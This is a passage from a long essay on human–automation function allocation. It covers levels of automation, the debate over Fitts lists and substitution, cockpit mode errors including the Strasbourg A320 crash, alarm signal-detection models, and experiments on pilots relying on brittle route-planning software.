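According to Sheridan's book, he and Verplank never intended their levels to guide design. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan as writing in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected. The 1978 report therefore deserves less of the blame, but what the levels are for remains an open question.

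Kaber answered, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, that levels are useful and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful in safety-critical work, and that 65 years after the Fitts list, researchers may reject an idea without having a replacement ready. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thought that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

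Engineers are divided on whether levels are useful. The FAA's design guidance chapter *Automation* has a section on function allocation and levels of automation. But at a 2014 workshop for petroleum engineers, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels useful for designing automated drilling, and nobody said yes. SAE adopted its own scale for cars, although the 2016 version left out automatic emergency braking, so it would not have covered the collision system described earlier.

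Cummings makes a more modest defence, which is also the most convincing. Most engineers have little training in how people work with complex systems, and they want a way to decide how much to automate. The levels showed them the options and gave them terms for debating competing designs. An engineer who reads that a standby pump will "start automatically under operator supervision" could reasonably take this as level 5, 6 or 7. The engineer can ask which one is meant in a minute, and so learn whether the pump will start if nobody responds.

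Even so, Cummings found a different framework more useful for teaching engineers. It combines Rasmussen's skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviours with the task's uncertainty, and adds expertise as a fourth kind of behaviour. Machines suit skill-based tasks with reliable sensors and little uncertainty, such as holding an aircraft at a set height, while people are better suited to unfamiliar situations that call for judgement.

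Her example is the airliner that lost its engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009. The captain judged the river a better choice than a nearby airport, while the flight control system trimmed the aircraft and worked out the best gliding speed. A designer could label the captain's choice level 1 and the trimming level 7 or higher. Those labels would be accurate but would not show that the captain's plan depended on a steady glide, or that the glide was useful only because he had chosen somewhere to land.

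## Whether automation replaces human work or changes it

Cognitive systems engineers use the term "substitution" for the assumption that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work. A designer makes this assumption by assigning level 1 to the captain's decision to land on the Hudson and level 7 to trimming the aircraft. This treats the flight as two separate jobs, which is safe only if each job stays much the same whoever does the other. Bounded automation relies on the same assumption, because its advocates expect the tasks left to a person to stay the same.

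### The argument against substitution

Lists like Fitts's are nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Woods argued that no such list can help people and automation coordinate.

Their argument starts from the claim that people and computers don't have fixed strengths and weaknesses. The operator of the old heated vessel knew that its valve stuck near the closed end because she moved it all day. An analyst comparing her with a controller would have listed spotting valve trouble as one of her strengths. Once the controller moves the valve, she loses the practice and feel behind that strength, and the analyst's comparison is no longer accurate.

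They also argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, retell an example from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods. A hospital had introduced new technology to monitor patients on cardiopulmonary bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to prepare the display before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window to the screen. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again each time. This chore would have been hard to predict from a list comparing people with machines, because nobody had to do it before the machine arrived.

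Dekker and Woods conclude that "who does what" is the wrong question because it treats automation as just moving tasks between people and machines, when it really changes the kind of work people do. They would ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together". Christoffersen and Woods (2002) put this in more practical terms in *How to make automated systems team players*. They say users need to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it easily when they think they should intervene.

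The premises are well supported, but the conclusion goes beyond them. If automating a task changes the remaining work, a designer can't allocate tasks only by comparing the abilities of people and machines. The designer still has to decide whether the controller or the operator moves the valve, and a controller that is easy to watch and redirect could still be the wrong one to put in charge of it.

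The critics accept that substitution sometimes works. Hollnagel and Dekker say it works only if the parts don't interact and don't wear appreciably. A factory can meet these conditions when it exchanges one welding robot for another of the same model. Replacing a human welder with a robot behind a fence comes fairly close to meeting them, although somebody now has to clear the robot's jams.

Hollnagel and Woods also discussed the left-over principle, the policy of automating whatever one can and leaving the rest to people. In their 2005 book they accepted it on the condition that the automation will always work correctly and never suddenly need a person's help. Full automation therefore makes sense only where designers can anticipate every situation, and Hollnagel and Woods doubted whether such cases exist. Otherwise people are left with tasks too trivial to be worth automating, such as sweeping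 the floor, and problems too rare or too complicated for the designers to analyse. An advocate of bounded automation could accept nearly all of this, but would probably think that automation meets the condition more often, at least when the machine operates behind a fence.

### In defence of the Fitts list

Sixty years after Fitts and his colleagues published their list, Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou of Delft University of Technology defended it as a scientific theory. On their reading, the list explains or predicts engineers' decisions rather than guiding them. Engineers automate a function only if a machine surpasses a person at it.

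De Winter and Dodou judged the Fitts list by six criteria for appraising theories, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it describes known cases. They accepted that it omits a great deal, such as job satisfaction, learning, cost and the links between functions. But every theory leaves things out, and more detailed models of function allocation tend to apply only to narrow cases. One uses a model of the driver's mind to calculate how long a car should wait between messages, whereas the Fitts list covers cars, aircraft and robots in 11 short statements.

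They also found that the 1951 report had anticipated many of the criticisms. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill. Hollnagel and Dekker present Fitts as treating people as fallible machines, and quote him as regretting that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". But the page number they give for this sentence is in the report's front matter, and the foreword there, by Morris Viteles, also quotes a warning against relying only on the machine as a model of human behaviour.

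De Winter and Dodou object mainly that the critics' theories of partnership between people and machines give no guidance on whether to automate a particular function. Such theories are also hard to test, because whether a cockpit's pilots and computers cooperate is judged by how well the cockpit works.

Their own theory has a similar problem. As evidence that it describes practice, they cite general accounts in which designers assign data collection and automatic control to machines and leave diagnosis and planning to people. They didn't take a sample of functions, predict which ones designers would automate, and count how many predictions were right. Many designers also learned the list as students, so their decisions may agree with it because they followed it. Even a perfect prediction of what designers do wouldn't settle whether they ought to do it, which is what Dekker and Woods were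 disputing.

In *Work-focused analysis and design*, Lintern (2012), himself a cognitive engineer, agreed that the critics had raised real issues but thought that their remedies could "cripple our discipline" if widely adopted. In De Winter and Dodou's blunter report of his view, nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon a concrete interest in function allocation. Lintern has a point about the discipline itself, since Vicente's cognitive work analysis devotes part of a phase to dividing work between people and machines.

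Military engineers had run into the same difficulty earlier. A NATO group reviewed the human engineering techniques in use in different countries between 1988 and 1991 and concluded that function allocation was the weakest class of technique. The group then held a workshop on improving it. Beevis and Essens report in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* that the participants still saw a clear need for function allocation.

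The most useful answer covers both who does what and how they coordinate. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* separates taskwork, the functions that meet the goals of the job, from teamwork, the functions that coordinate the people and machines doing it. Dividing the taskwork among them creates the need for this coordination. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it receives, and to handle all of them together, including the teamwork.

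Suppose a controller takes over all of the heated vessel's functions except noticing that the thermometer has failed. The operator used to catch a bad thermometer by comparing its reading with what she had just done to the valve. Now she needs a display of the valve's position, has to remember to look at it, and has to know how the controller responds to a false reading. None of these requirements was among the vessel's original functions. A designer who lists them can check whether one person could meet them all during a busy shift, and change the allocation of functions if not.

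This procedure takes Dekker and Woods's premises seriously while keeping function allocation, and the field seems to have moved in a similar direction. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) keeps allocation but argues that everyone with a stake in the wider work system should consider it, including those who commission and use the system. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) is about how to allocate functions, and it cites Dekker and Woods for the need to go beyond "who does what".

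### Surprises in the cockpit

Airliners are a good test of the dispute because computers took over much of the flying from pilots within a few years in the 1980s. The central machine was the flight management system. Pilots type in a route, and the system can steer the aircraft along it, manage the climb and descent, and control the thrust. It has many modes, each with its own rules. For example, one mode holds a chosen rate of descent, and another holds a chosen angle.

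In 1989 the American researcher Earl Wiener wrote in *Reflections on Human Error* that automation had changed the pilots' role, and with it the types and severity of their errors. He thought the result might be fewer errors but more critical ones. He wrote that experience had been far from what substitution predicts, which is that the new system would remove the errors pilots made in this work and introduce few new ones.

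Wiener had surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners with such a system. A little over half agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, even after more than a year of flying the aircraft. This was a large share of experienced professionals, but "surprise" could mean anything from brief puzzlement at a harmless change of thrust to nearly hitting a mountain.

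*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) brought together two studies of what surprised pilots of the Boeing 737-300. Nadine Sarter was then working with Woods at Ohio State University. For the first study, *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, they collected difficulties that pilots had reported or the researchers had observed. Pilots had learned enough in training to make the system work, especially in standard situations. But they described being surprised when it changed mode without a command, either because the aircraft had reached a target or because the system was protecting it from an unsafe condition.

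In the second study, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated flight that included tasks chosen to probe their knowledge of the system. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots in both studies became proficient at standard operations. Even with considerable experience, though, they had trouble tracking what the system was doing in certain situations and had gaps in their understanding of how it was put together. Sarter and Woods blamed this partly on displays that made the system's behaviour hard to see.

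These methods can show that a kind of misunderstanding exists, but not how often it occurs on ordinary flights. Pilots tend to remember and report unusual events, and the researchers designed the simulated flight to bring out difficulties.

Woods and Sarter (1998) explain in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that an automation surprise begins with a gap between what the crew think the system will do and what it is set up to do. A wrong entry or a mode change that nobody commanded can cause this gap. Crews generally discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have started down, rather than from the display that names the current mode. By then there may be little time to recover. Researchers have since found that pilots pay very little attention to the mode display when they don't expect a change.

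According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise pilots when three things coincide: it acts without an immediate instruction, the pilots' understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The researchers found many such surprises in full simulations and occasional ones in airline service, most of them harmless, though a very few contributed to accidents.

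Some of the new work fell to airline training departments, whose managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than airlines had time to teach. The departments taught a set number of basic modes and expected pilots to learn the rest while carrying passengers. Pilots had not needed to learn these modes when they flew the descent by hand, so any estimate of the work the automation saved should account for the time spent learning them.

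### The same digits in two modes

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. It descended far too steeply and hit a mountainside near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The crew seem to have planned a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots set the descent by turning a knob below a small window, and a separate button determined whether the number in the window was an angle or a rate of descent.

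| Mode | What the window showed | What the aircraft did | The same descent in other terms, at 140 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | −3.3 | Descended at 3.3 degrees | About 820 feet a minute |
| Vertical speed | −33 | Descended at 3,300 feet a minute | About 13 degrees |

The last column is the aircraft's ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet a minute, and 14,200 × tan 3.3° is about 820 feet a minute. The aircraft actually descended at around 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the rate it needed.

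A pilot who dialled in the right digits for an angle while the system was set for a rate would have made a mode error, meaning an action that would be right in one mode but that he takes while the machine is in another. Hollnagel and Dekker describe automatic machines in a way that makes the structure of such an error plain. A machine has a set *S* of internal states and a set *We* of inputs that it recognises, and a rule δ determines its output from both:

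δ: *S* × *We* → *O*

where *O* is the set of outputs. The input "33" therefore has no fixed meaning. Together with the angle state it produces a normal approach, and together with the rate state it produces a dive. Hollnagel and Dekker's complaint is that such a design works only if the pilot always reads the state correctly before supplying the input.

The French commission of inquiry said it had not established with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It considered it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value, and highly unlikely, though possible, that the control panel had malfunctioned. SA Technologies, a consultancy that specialises in situation awareness, also lists the accident in its slides as a "possible" mode awareness error. Later writers who use Strasbourg as the standard example of mode error often leave out this uncertainty.

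Whichever explanation is right, the crew failed to notice the descent for about a minute, although their displays showed the vertical speed, the nose-down attitude and the rising airspeed. Air traffic control had put them in a poor position to line up with the runway, so they were busy correcting their course and preparing the aircraft for landing, and they had to start down almost at once. This fits a general pattern that Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle, in which the demands of dealing with a machine tend to increase when the process is most demanding.

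Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated this situation in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Airline pilots monitored approaches flown at a set angle, and on one approach the experimenter secretly selected the vertical speed mode. Most of the pilots did not notice the fast descent until the aircraft was well below its intended path. The result doesn't prove what happened at Strasbourg, but it makes one crew's carelessness a less convincing explanation.

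The Strasbourg crash is evidence against the idea that automation simply replaces human work, because a pilot flying by hand could not have made this error. To descend at 3,300 feet a minute, he would have had to push the nose down and hold it there. Crews flying by hand had still been hitting mountains in cloud for decades, for other reasons. The automation took over the task of holding a descent and did it very accurately, but it also added the new task of knowing what the number in the window meant.

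Airbus later changed the window to show the rate of descent with all four digits. The repair was cheap and sensible, but Woods and Sarter would still call it local, since it does not help a crew that misunderstands some other mode.

### What two official reviews concluded

In 1994 another Airbus, an A300, crashed at Nagoya in Japan after a pilot accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing and the crew then struggled against the autopilot. The FAA responded by setting up a team to study how crews interacted with modern cockpits. The team's 1996 report found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation, including which mode the automation was in. It traced these to connected shortcomings in design, training and regulation rather than to a few bad pilots or displays.

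That is close to what Sarter and Woods had been arguing, but it isn't fully independent support because both had participated in the FAA team's work, as their 1998 paper acknowledges. However, the team drew on accident and incident reports that Sarter and Woods had not collected, and its members came from several backgrounds.

A larger working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, the same one that described airlines dropping strict hierarchies of automation levels, reported to the FAA in 2013. It credited automatic systems with making flight safer and more precise. It also found that pilots still confused modes and made errors programming the flight management system, more than 20 years after the first studies. Pilots sometimes relied too heavily on the automation and were reluctant to intervene. But the group also found that pilots frequently dealt with risks that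 neither the equipment nor the procedures covered, and that the aviation system depended on their doing so.

Mode errors have persisted, which suggests that they were not only early problems with a new technology. More practice may not prevent them. When researchers gave airline pilots difficult scenarios with the automatic flight system, the pilots' understanding of the automation predicted how well they did, but their flying experience and their experience with automation did not.

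### Why accident rates don't settle the dispute

Commercial flying became much safer over the same decades. In the early 1960s, jet airliners had several fatal accidents per million departures, and by the 2010s the figure was well below one. A defender of the Fitts list might fairly doubt that substitution is very harmful, since the industry gave machines the routine flying, much as the list would recommend, and achieved one of the best safety records in transport.

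Automation can change people's errors and still reduce the total. In an invented example, older airliners have 30 fatal accidents in every 10 million flights, and a new system would prevent 20 of them but cause 2 of a new kind. The total falls to 12. One accident in 6 now involves the new kind of error, which may make the system look harmful even though it saved hundreds of lives. The falling accident rate is therefore compatible with the many reports of mode confusion, and neither can show how many accidents automation prevented or caused.

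The fall also had many causes. Engines became more reliable, weather radar and simulators improved, and airliners gained devices that warn pilots of approaching ground. These devices are a nearly pure example of bounded automation, since they apply a fixed rule to a few measurements while people fly the aircraft. Air Inter had not fitted one to the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg.

Dekker and Woods's strongest claim is that methods based on substitution "cannot provide progress" on coordination. If the claim means that dividing tasks this way can't make a joint system safer, aviation's record counts against it. The record doesn't contradict their premises, because pilots did acquire new tasks and make new errors, as those premises suggest, while the accident rate kept falling.

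Woods and Sarter attribute the low number of accidents to the skill of the people involved. Pilots and airlines work around the system's faults with cautionary notes, recipes and rules about which features to avoid. This explanation is plausible, and the 2013 finding about pilots dealing with unplanned risks supports it. But it is hard to refute, because few accidents could be taken as evidence that people are compensating and many as evidence that the design is bad. Counting how often crews step in to correct the automation, and assessing what would have happened if they hadn't, would be more informative than counting crashes.

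Some of the workarounds amount to limits on automation that users set themselves. Airlines told Woods and Sarter that they didn't use certain features, or had restricted parts of the system in difficult situations. One training manager thought the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". Deciding when to do that has been hard. More than 15 years later, an airline captain wrote an article called "Switching off automation: we know why, but not when" in *Hindsight 20* (2014), an issue of the safety magazine published by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency.

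## What happens when a case falls outside the machine's competence

A pilot who has to decide when to switch off a machine must first recognise that it has met a case it can't handle. A machine is brittle if its performance falls sharply on cases its designers didn't build it for. The usual protection against brittleness is to keep a person in the loop and let her make the final decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) call this a "safety valve" in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*.

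Some cases outside the machine's competence are easy to spot, such as a thermometer reading beyond the end of its scale. But a brittle machine may give a wrong answer that looks just like its right ones, so a person can act as a safeguard only if they can tell the two apart.

### A machine that is usually right

Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* examines a hypothetical computer consultant, an expert system that its developers judge by whether its solutions are "usually" correct. The user starts a session, and the machine controls what data she supplies. It then offers a solution, which it may justify if she asks, and she accepts or overrides it.

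Suppose a technician uses such a program to diagnose a noisy pump. She types in the gauge readings it prompts her for, and it displays a diagnosis of a worn bearing. The program can't read the gauges or replace the bearing, so its developers have left both jobs to her. She also has to catch its mistakes. Woods thought designers of such systems were using the human as an interface between the machine and its surroundings. If users rejected the machine's solutions, designers tended to treat this as a problem with the users. One pair of designers suggested letting doctors enter the facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them.

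The technician is responsible for the pump and can in principle overrule the program. In practice she can only accept or reject what it offers, and Woods expected many people in her position to end up always accepting or always rejecting. She may never overrule the program if doing so wrongly would get her into serious trouble. If she distrusts it, she may find a reason to reject every recommendation. Woods called this a double-bind between responsibility and authority. It seldom arises when a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, because the specialist generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

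Filtering out bad answers is also hard. The technician might notice that an answer looks odd for the fault, or remember that the program usually gets such faults wrong. Both take experience, which she may lose if the program does most of the diagnosing. The program's confidence figures can also mislead her. If it gives bearing wear 0.8 and a blocked inlet 0.4, she will probably conclude that wear is twice as likely, but the method behind such figures often justified only ranking wear above the blocked inlet. An explanation could help, but Woods had heard commercial developers worry that showing users the program's rules would help competitors copy it.

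The technician could diagnose the fault herself and compare her answer with the program's. Woods objected that both would then be doing the same job, when they might be more reliable if each contributed something different. This approach also saves her no work. But Woods's objection is weaker if the technician and the program tend to make different mistakes, because a second opinion can then be valuable.

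Woods judged a design by whether the person and machine together performed better than either could alone. (Vaccaro and colleagues used a similar standard in their 2024 meta-analysis, comparing human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone.) Woods warned that a badly designed pair might do worse than the machine by itself. His argument was about an imaginary machine, and he left readers to judge how closely real ones resembled it. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) went on to study technicians using a troubleshooting expert system.

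### Two detectors in a row

Woods and the psychologist Robert Sorkin modeled the simpler case of an alarm mathematically. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats the machine and the person as two detectors in a row. The machine monitors a process and sounds an alarm if it detects signs of a problem. The person then looks at the evidence and decides whether the alarm is real.

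The model comes from signal detection theory, which describes a detector by its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the detector separates faults from normal running, and the threshold is how much evidence it needs before it sounds the alarm. An engineer can lower the threshold by changing one setting, and the machine will then catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Improving sensitivity takes a better sensor or program.

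Suppose a machine checks 1,000 cases, of which 20 are faults. It catches 95 percent of the faults, which is 19, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49. The operator gets 68 alarms, of which only 19, or 28 percent, are real. The machine classifies 95 percent of all cases correctly, but most of its alarms are false because faults are rare.

The table shows the same machine at three thresholds, assuming the evidence follows the usual bell curves. The last two columns assume the operator picks alarms at random, is always right about those she checks, and has time for 30 or 100 checks.

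| Threshold | Faults flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Faults found with 30 checks | Faults found with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 7 | 70% | 16 | 16 |
| Middle | 19 | 49 | 28% | 8 | 19 |
| Loose | 20 | 164 | 11% | 3 | 11 |

By one common measure, the percentage of faults caught minus the percentage of normal cases flagged, the middle setting is the best of the three. But an operator with time for only 30 checks finds twice as many faults with the strict setting. If she has time for 100, the middle setting is best, and if she can check everything, the loose one finds the most. Sorkin and Woods also concluded that the threshold that works best for the machine alone, which designers usually chose, is not the best for the machine and operator together. They expected large gains from setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

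An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. At the middle setting, the chance of a fault is 2 percent before an alarm and 28 percent after one, which is a good reason to look at the gauges. Woods therefore advised treating the machine's output as evidence for the person to weigh, not as a solution to accept or reject. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the threshold, since the chance of a fault after an alarm at the loose setting is only 11 percent.

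A loose threshold also makes an alarm's silence more trustworthy. About one silent case in 930 has a fault at the middle setting, compared with about one in 4,000 at the loose setting. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean trusting its silence. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while missed faults reduce reliance. When operators can rely on silence, they are free to pay attention to other work.

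Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), found that fewer misses can be worth the extra false alarms. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. They were helped by an alert that was right only 75 percent of the time. In one experiment it made as many false alarms as misses, and in the other four times as many. With more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots complied less with the alert but judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

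That result is hard to apply to a power plant, because more than half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a conflicting course. By my calculation from the published counts, even the "false-alarm-prone" system was right about 78 percent of its alerts in the first experiment and 72 percent in the second. Wickens and Colcombe point out that false alarm rates rise when the events being detected are rare, and that in some air traffic systems well over half of the alarms may be false. They also tested a three-level alert that could signal "maybe", which Sorkin and Woods's work had encouraged, and found no benefit over an on-off alert.

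The person's check is most useful if she has information that the machine lacks. If she confirms a temperature alarm by reading the thermometer that triggered it, she will not catch a false alarm caused by a broken thermometer. An experiment on correlation and response bias in alerted-monitor displays varied how much of their information the person and the alarm had in common. The more they had in common, the worse the pair was at telling normal states from abnormal ones, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

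The calculation for the 1,000 cases also leaves out brittleness, because it applies one average detection rate to every kind of fault. A machine that catches 95 percent of faults may catch every familiar fault but miss any new kind. No alarm would alert the operator to a new fault, and searching by hand through the 932 cases without alarms would defeat the purpose of the machine.

### Thirty pilots and one bad suggestion

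A machine that proposes a plan poses a harder problem than an alarm, because the person may start to think about the task in the machine's terms. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* with 30 professional pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used a program that displayed maps, weather and routes to decide whether and how to reroute an aircraft after take-off because of storms.

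The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three designs:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route from point to point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Suggestion on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the computer also proposed a route as soon as the case loaded, aiming for no turbulence and no rain.

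After about an hour and a half of training, all the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The program was brittle in the third case, in which an aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio with thunderstorms scattered over much of the route. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have grown together and closed the gap. A western route was clearly better, despite some moderate turbulence near the end.

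| Case | Choice counted | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's northern route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | North of the storm, the more efficient side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | North of the storm, slightly shorter but nearer its path | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

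In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those who sketched kept further away from it. Drawing the route made them zoom in on the point where they had to choose the next leg. There they could see how close the shorter leg ran to the storm, and some began asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map and were satisfied. Layton and colleagues considered both choices reasonable, but admitted they had not predicted the difference because they had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast themselves.

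In the second case, the pilots who sketched did worse. Four of the ten went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer because of headwinds. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the map of the winds. The computer accounted for the winds, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get its suggestions went north.

The third case is the best remembered. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the comparison is between four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it, and by a standard exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time. The numbers in the first two cases are much stronger evidence that the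 computer's suggestions changed what pilots did. In the third, the recordings of pilots thinking aloud are more informative than the count.

The pilots did not simply obey the computer. Nine of the ten who got an automatic suggestion worked out at least one quite different route in detail, compared with five of those who sketched. Several considered the western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone, then took the eastern route because it was the one left. They judged the alternative strictly but did not ask how certain the forecast was around the computer's route. One of these pilots told the researchers afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

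For this reason, Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. A designer who accepts it will probably tell pilots to be more careful or make them do more of the work. But these pilots had already examined an alternative. The pilot who chose the eastern route without any suggestion had also drawn every leg of it himself. He chose each point to avoid the nearest storm and never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. Another pilot who sketched a route went east around all the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

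By Woods's standard, the pair performed quite differently in the second and third cases. In the second, pilots who saw an automatic suggestion did better than pilots who sketched and as well as the computer alone. In the third, the computer alone would have chosen the poor route every time, while six of the ten pilots who saw its suggestion caught the mistake. Having pilots check the computer was therefore far better than having no check. But nine of the ten pilots who sketched avoided that route, so seeing the suggestion may have made some pilots worse at catching the error.

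A rough calculation can compare the time saved with the added risk. If we assume that ordinary flights resemble the second case and that one flight in 100, an invented figure, resembles the third, then over 1,000 flights automatic suggestions would save about 8 minutes on 40% of the 990 ordinary flights, or 3,168 minutes in all. They would also put three more aircraft on the poor route. The suggestions would be worthwhile only if flying one aircraft between two severe storms was less bad than about 18 hours of delay. Few airlines would accept that trade-off, but if only one flight in 100,000 resembled the third case, the figure would be about 18,000 hours and the decision would be much less obvious. These estimates are based on groups of ten pilots, so the real figures could be very different.

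Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer keep suggesting routes but show the best one on each side of the storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. It might also warn pilots when a route ran close to a developing storm. The researchers saw that pilots could still focus on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all the displayed routes were bad.

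The fourth case shows that the machine's preferred route isn't always the right standard for judging pilots' choices. Going south of the storm took 3 minutes longer and used about 2 percent more fuel, but it avoided the side towards which the storm was moving. Experienced pilots disagreed about whether the extra safety was worth it. A program that counted every southern route as a mistake would have been wrong about some of them.

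### Whether people should see the machine's answer first

People often cite the flight-planning work as evidence that a machine should withhold its advice until the person has thought about the problem. Smith, McCoy and Layton's 1997 paper comes close to this conclusion. It covers 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and concludes that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how they assess the situation and compare alternatives. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the dispatchers' experiment as identical to the pilots', so the dispatchers' experiment is a useful check with a second profession.

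The pilots' results support the claim that early advice affects people's thinking, but they are much weaker evidence that its timing causes the harm. The group that sketched never saw a suggested route, so comparing it with the automatic group mixes the effect of getting advice with the effect of getting it early. The better comparison is between the automatic group, which saw a suggestion at once, and the pilots who had to ask for one. In the brittle case, four pilots in the automatic group chose the poor route, as did three of those who had to ask. Even this comparison is imperfect, because pilots could ask for a route before thinking much about the problem, and the limits they set affected which route they got.

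The cases came in a fixed order, so every pilot with an automatic suggestion had seen two good ones before the bad one, and some may have trusted the third because of the first two. The experiment therefore also can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the machine's good record. The order is realistic, though, since a usually correct machine builds up such a record.

Woods had already described critiquing, a design in which the person first makes a plan and the machine then comments on it. ATTENDING, a program from 1983, critiqued a physician's plan for managing a patient. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues later studied a blood-bank aid that criticised users' answers instead of supplying its own. A critiquing program can warn users that a step requires something they have not done, point out a side effect, or remind them of information they have overlooked.

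Woods based part of his case for critiquing on studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help from a university's computer advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them and announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, though often a narrower one than the person had. In the better meetings, the adviser and the user worked out together what the problem was. However, the users in the better meetings were experienced with computers and may have been easier to help whatever the adviser did. The comparison is also about how useful the advice was, so it does not show whether users in either kind of meeting were better at catching an adviser's mistakes.

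A critic could have helped in the second flight-planning case. If a pilot drew a route south of the storm, the program could show that headwinds would make it about 8 minutes longer than a northern one. He would still look closely at each leg, and would also have the computer's wind data. But he would have to draw a complete route before getting any help, which could matter if a storm is close.

In the third case, the same program would be a brittle critic. It would still treat the forecast as certain, so it would give no warning about the eastern route, and the pilot who drew that route might take the lack of a warning as approval. It might also warn the pilots who drew the western route about turbulence, the same objection that led others to abandon it. A critiquing program can therefore still give bad advice, but a pilot who has already compared the routes has his own reasons to weigh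 against it. He may also become attached to his first plan and ignore a warning that is right.

Cognitive systems engineers still favour machines that let people lead. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) drew 14 rules of thumb for designers from a review of 120 articles. The rules include making the technology no more assertive than it needs to be and having it defer to people. Twenty-one practitioners tried out successive versions, and the researchers revised the wording in response. The practitioners' comments can show whether designers find the rules clear and usable, but not whether people who use the resulting machines catch more bad advice.

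An experiment on timing would give everyone the same machine and the same advice. One group would see the machine's answer at once, another would see it only after committing to an answer of their own, and a third would get only criticism of their own plan. The machine would have to be right in some cases and misleading in others, as in the 2025 study of AI predictions for nurses by Morey, Rayo and colleagues. The order of the cases would also have to vary, so that some people saw a bad answer before they had come to trust the machine. With groups of ten, the experiment would have the same problem as the third flight-planning case. If the true rates of accepting a bad answer were 10 and 40 percent, each group would need about 30 people for a good chance of detecting the difference.

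## Whether a person can serve as the fallback

Automation limited to well-defined tasks needs someone to handle everything else. A technician who gets a bad diagnosis can see the answer and has some time to doubt it. An operator may have to notice that a controller is no longer controlling the process properly, work out why, and take over while the process is running, perhaps for the first time in months. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself makes people worse at this job.

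### Bainbridge's argument

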